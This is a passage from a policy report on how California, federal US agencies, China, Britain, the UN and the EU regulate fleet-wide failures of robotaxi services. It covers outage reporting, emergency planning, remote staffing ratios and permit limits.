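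The freeway ban applied to every Waymo car in California at once, which suits a defect that they all share. However, UA.News' *California bans Waymo from freeway trips* (2026) notes that the detours could raise fares. The detours also keep the cars on the local streets that a fleet-wide stoppage would block.

A broader suspension would be harder to impose. The DMV may immediately suspend cars that have an open federal recall on their driving system, but Waymo's software recalls have covered nearly its whole fleet. In a city that depends on robotaxis, suspending that many cars would cause the loss of service that officials want to avoid. The company would know that officials had good reason to hesitate.

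### A duty to report system-wide failures

California's newest law comes closest to regulating fleet-wide failures directly. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The service workers' union SEIU sponsored the bill, according to the California Senate's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), an analysis written while the legislature was still amending the bill.

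Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that the final law requires a company to tell local authorities where its cars are and what state they are in during a system-wide failure. In the blackout, this would have let dispatchers send ambulances around the stopped cars instead of discovering them one at a time. But a company can report this only if its own systems can still locate the cars, which may not be possible when its servers have failed.

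The law also requires "local incident technicians", who can come to the scene, and makes companies report how quickly they respond to incidents. This addresses the complaint that police and firefighters have become a free roadside service. It is unclear from the published summaries whether companies must add technicians as their fleets grow. A dozen technicians could be enough for ordinary breakdowns but far too few for a hundred stopped cars.

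Cities will be able to penalise a company if one of its cars blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. Of the three cases that San Francisco's fire department recorded during the blackout, perhaps only the one in which an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late would have exceeded that limit. Firefighters moved the car at the burning substation themselves. The limit applies to each car separately, so a company would owe nothing if ten of its cars each blocked a crew for 20 minutes in different places.

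Another provision regulates where remote drivers work and how they are licensed, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Engadget describes it as requiring drivers to be based in the United States and hold American licences. If it covers only staff who steer cars remotely, it will not affect most of Waymo's agents, who give advice instead. Either way, it would not address a shortage of agents.

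### San Francisco's case for duties that grow with the fleet

The California Public Utilities Commission opened a new proceeding on driverless passenger services, R.25-08-013, in August 2025. Its subjects included driver-assistance systems, partnerships between companies, and personally owned driverless cars (CPUC 2025). After the blackout four months later, the judge in the proceeding asked the companies and the city what had gone wrong.

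San Francisco replied in February 2026 that disaster planning should be an early priority. It asked the commission to work with the DMV to require an emergency plan from every driverless operator, suited to the size of its fleet and based on how the company had performed in real emergencies. Operators would have to consult local agencies on the plan, test it with them in exercises, and update it when they added cars or territory. They would also have to report the number, length and location of their stoppages to local authorities on request.

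The city mainly argued that these duties should grow with the fleet because "systemic risk increases as vehicle volume increases". It said it was less interested in settling blame for the blackout than in preparing for much larger fleets or disasters. It expects earthquakes, power failures and communications failures, and wants to know how a company would clear an evacuation route.

SFMTA gave two reasons for making the planning compulsory. The first was that, in its experience, companies cooperate best while they are waiting for a permit. The second was an earlier emergency in the city, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. The same thing happened during the blackout six months later.

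Two weeks before the city's filing, Waymo had told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the proceeding needed to address. It said that its cars had handled dark traffic signals in the vast majority of cases and that it had already made improvements to prevent similar trouble. It also described an incident team that works around the clock and a network of more than 100 specialists who can join it.

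In the same filing, Waymo opposed having to submit a new statement of on-road experience whenever it changes the conditions its cars drive in. The company argued that the requirement makes sense for newcomers but not for an operator whose cars have already shown what they can do. That argument is sound for how a single car drives but weaker for the fleet, because a company that has run 400 cars in a city has no experience of running 4,000 there.

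Waymo's remedies answer part of the city's case, since they deal with dark traffic signals and the 30-second rule now covers the hotline. But they don't show how the fleet would behave in an earthquake that also brings down the phone network. An exercise could reveal gaps before a disaster, and it would cost far less than a cap on the fleet. Its results would depend on who chose the scenario, so the city's request to take part seems well founded.

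The commission's response so far leaves out emergency planning, which has no entry in the contents list of CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026). Commissioner Matthew Baker issued this proposal on 4 September. It covers exemptions from older taxi and limousine rules, the reinstatement of suspended permits, disclosure of the conditions in which cars may drive, airports, and cars without human controls. It has no legal effect unless the commission votes for it, which could happen on 8 October at the earliest. The proceeding stays open for other subjects.

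Meanwhile, the commission's staff approved Waymo's expansion in a letter of 14 August, CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The letter accepts the company's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle, the Ojai. That plan concerns the people in the car, whereas the city had requested a plan for stranded fleets and blocked streets.

The commission does collect the information needed to write one. In November 2024, CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* required more detailed reports of stoppages. Waymo claims confidentiality for these reports, so the city can't use them to plan. San Francisco asked the commission to reject that claim quickly, noting that ride-hailing companies had fought over similar data for more than a decade.

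The city is also working on plans that don't need a new rule. At the March hearing, supervisors asked Waymo to join a project to develop ways of coordinating in major emergencies. The transportation authorities of San Francisco and neighbouring Contra Costa County have a federal grant for the project, and Waymo's participation is voluntary.

### Federal action in the United States

NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, can make a company recall every car with a safety defect, and a software recall reaches the whole fleet. But recalls address problems with the car, so NHTSA may not be able to order one if the problem is that a company has too few remote agents.

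The agency has begun to look at how driverless cars affect emergency services. In a letter to developers dated 8 July 2026, it said it had found "a clear pattern" of the cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. Legal 500 reports that the agency told developers to make fixing this a priority and said it would keep using its enforcement powers. Its examples, of cars driving into emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, involve individual cars rather than a whole fleet.

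On 3 September the Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles, known as AV 5.0. The strategy creates no new obligations, but it sets out a first step towards federal performance standards for automated driving systems. Those standards could in principle cover how a car behaves when it loses its connection or gets no answer. States would probably still regulate operators' staffing and the number of cars in a city.

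### China's halt to new permits

In response to the Wuhan outage, China's authorities reportedly stopped issuing new robotaxi permits nationwide in April 2026, including to companies whose cars had not failed. This kept fleets from growing while officials looked for a cause, but existing cars outside Wuhan stayed on the road, using software and servers that might have had the same weakness.

Permits had resumed by July, but Baidu still had not disclosed the cause of the outage. Other operators therefore could not learn from the failure, and other cities could not check whether their own fleets were exposed to it.

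China already had a rule that ties remote staffing to fleet size. Guidelines its transport ministry issued in December 2023 allow driverless taxis with remote safety staff in areas a city has approved, but require at least one remote staff member for every three cars. That is three times the staffing the blackout example calls for. But a staffing ratio protects only against a surge of requests from cars, and only while those requests can reach the staff.

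### Britain, the United Nations and the European Union

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard for individual automated cars, which must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. The Act also creates licences for companies that run cars with nobody in charge on board, and makes those companies responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. How well the Act limits a fleet-wide failure depends largely on its detailed regulations, which could require an operator to show that it can respond to problems on many journeys at once.

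Local bodies have more say than they do in California. A driverless service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority, and ministers must consult the emergency services and road authorities before they grant a permit. The permit can carry conditions, so these bodies could press for a limit on the number of cars or for joint exercises. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame, which would have been valuable after the Wuhan outage.

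A United Nations working group agreed on a draft regulation for automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's vehicle forum, which was due to vote on it in June. Countries that apply such regulations use them to approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring of the cars in use. Monitoring could detect a fault shared by many cars, but the approval is the same regardless of how many cars of that type are on the road.

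UN Regulation 156 already requires manufacturers to have a controlled process for software updates. If an update fails to install, the car must be able to return to its earlier software or a safe state. That safeguard would not have helped with the school-bus release, which installed correctly. The regulation does not require a staged rollout, which might have contained the problem.

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Once these duties apply, the supplier of such a system will have to make it robust, for which the Act suggests backup plans, and allow for human oversight. Suppliers will have two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. (The Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but for the dangers of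 the most capable general-purpose AI models.)

The Act mostly leaves driving software to the EU's vehicle approval rules. When the EU first allowed the approval of fully automated vehicles in 2022, it limited each type to 1,500 vehicles a year across the Union. This slows the spread of a new design while there is little experience with it, but a company could still put all 1,500 in one city.

The high-risk rules would probably cover an AI system that controls a city's traffic signals, but probably not a robotaxi company's dispatch software, because it neither drives a car nor manages public traffic. Dispatch software can still send hundreds of cars to the same junction, and its failure can stop a whole service.
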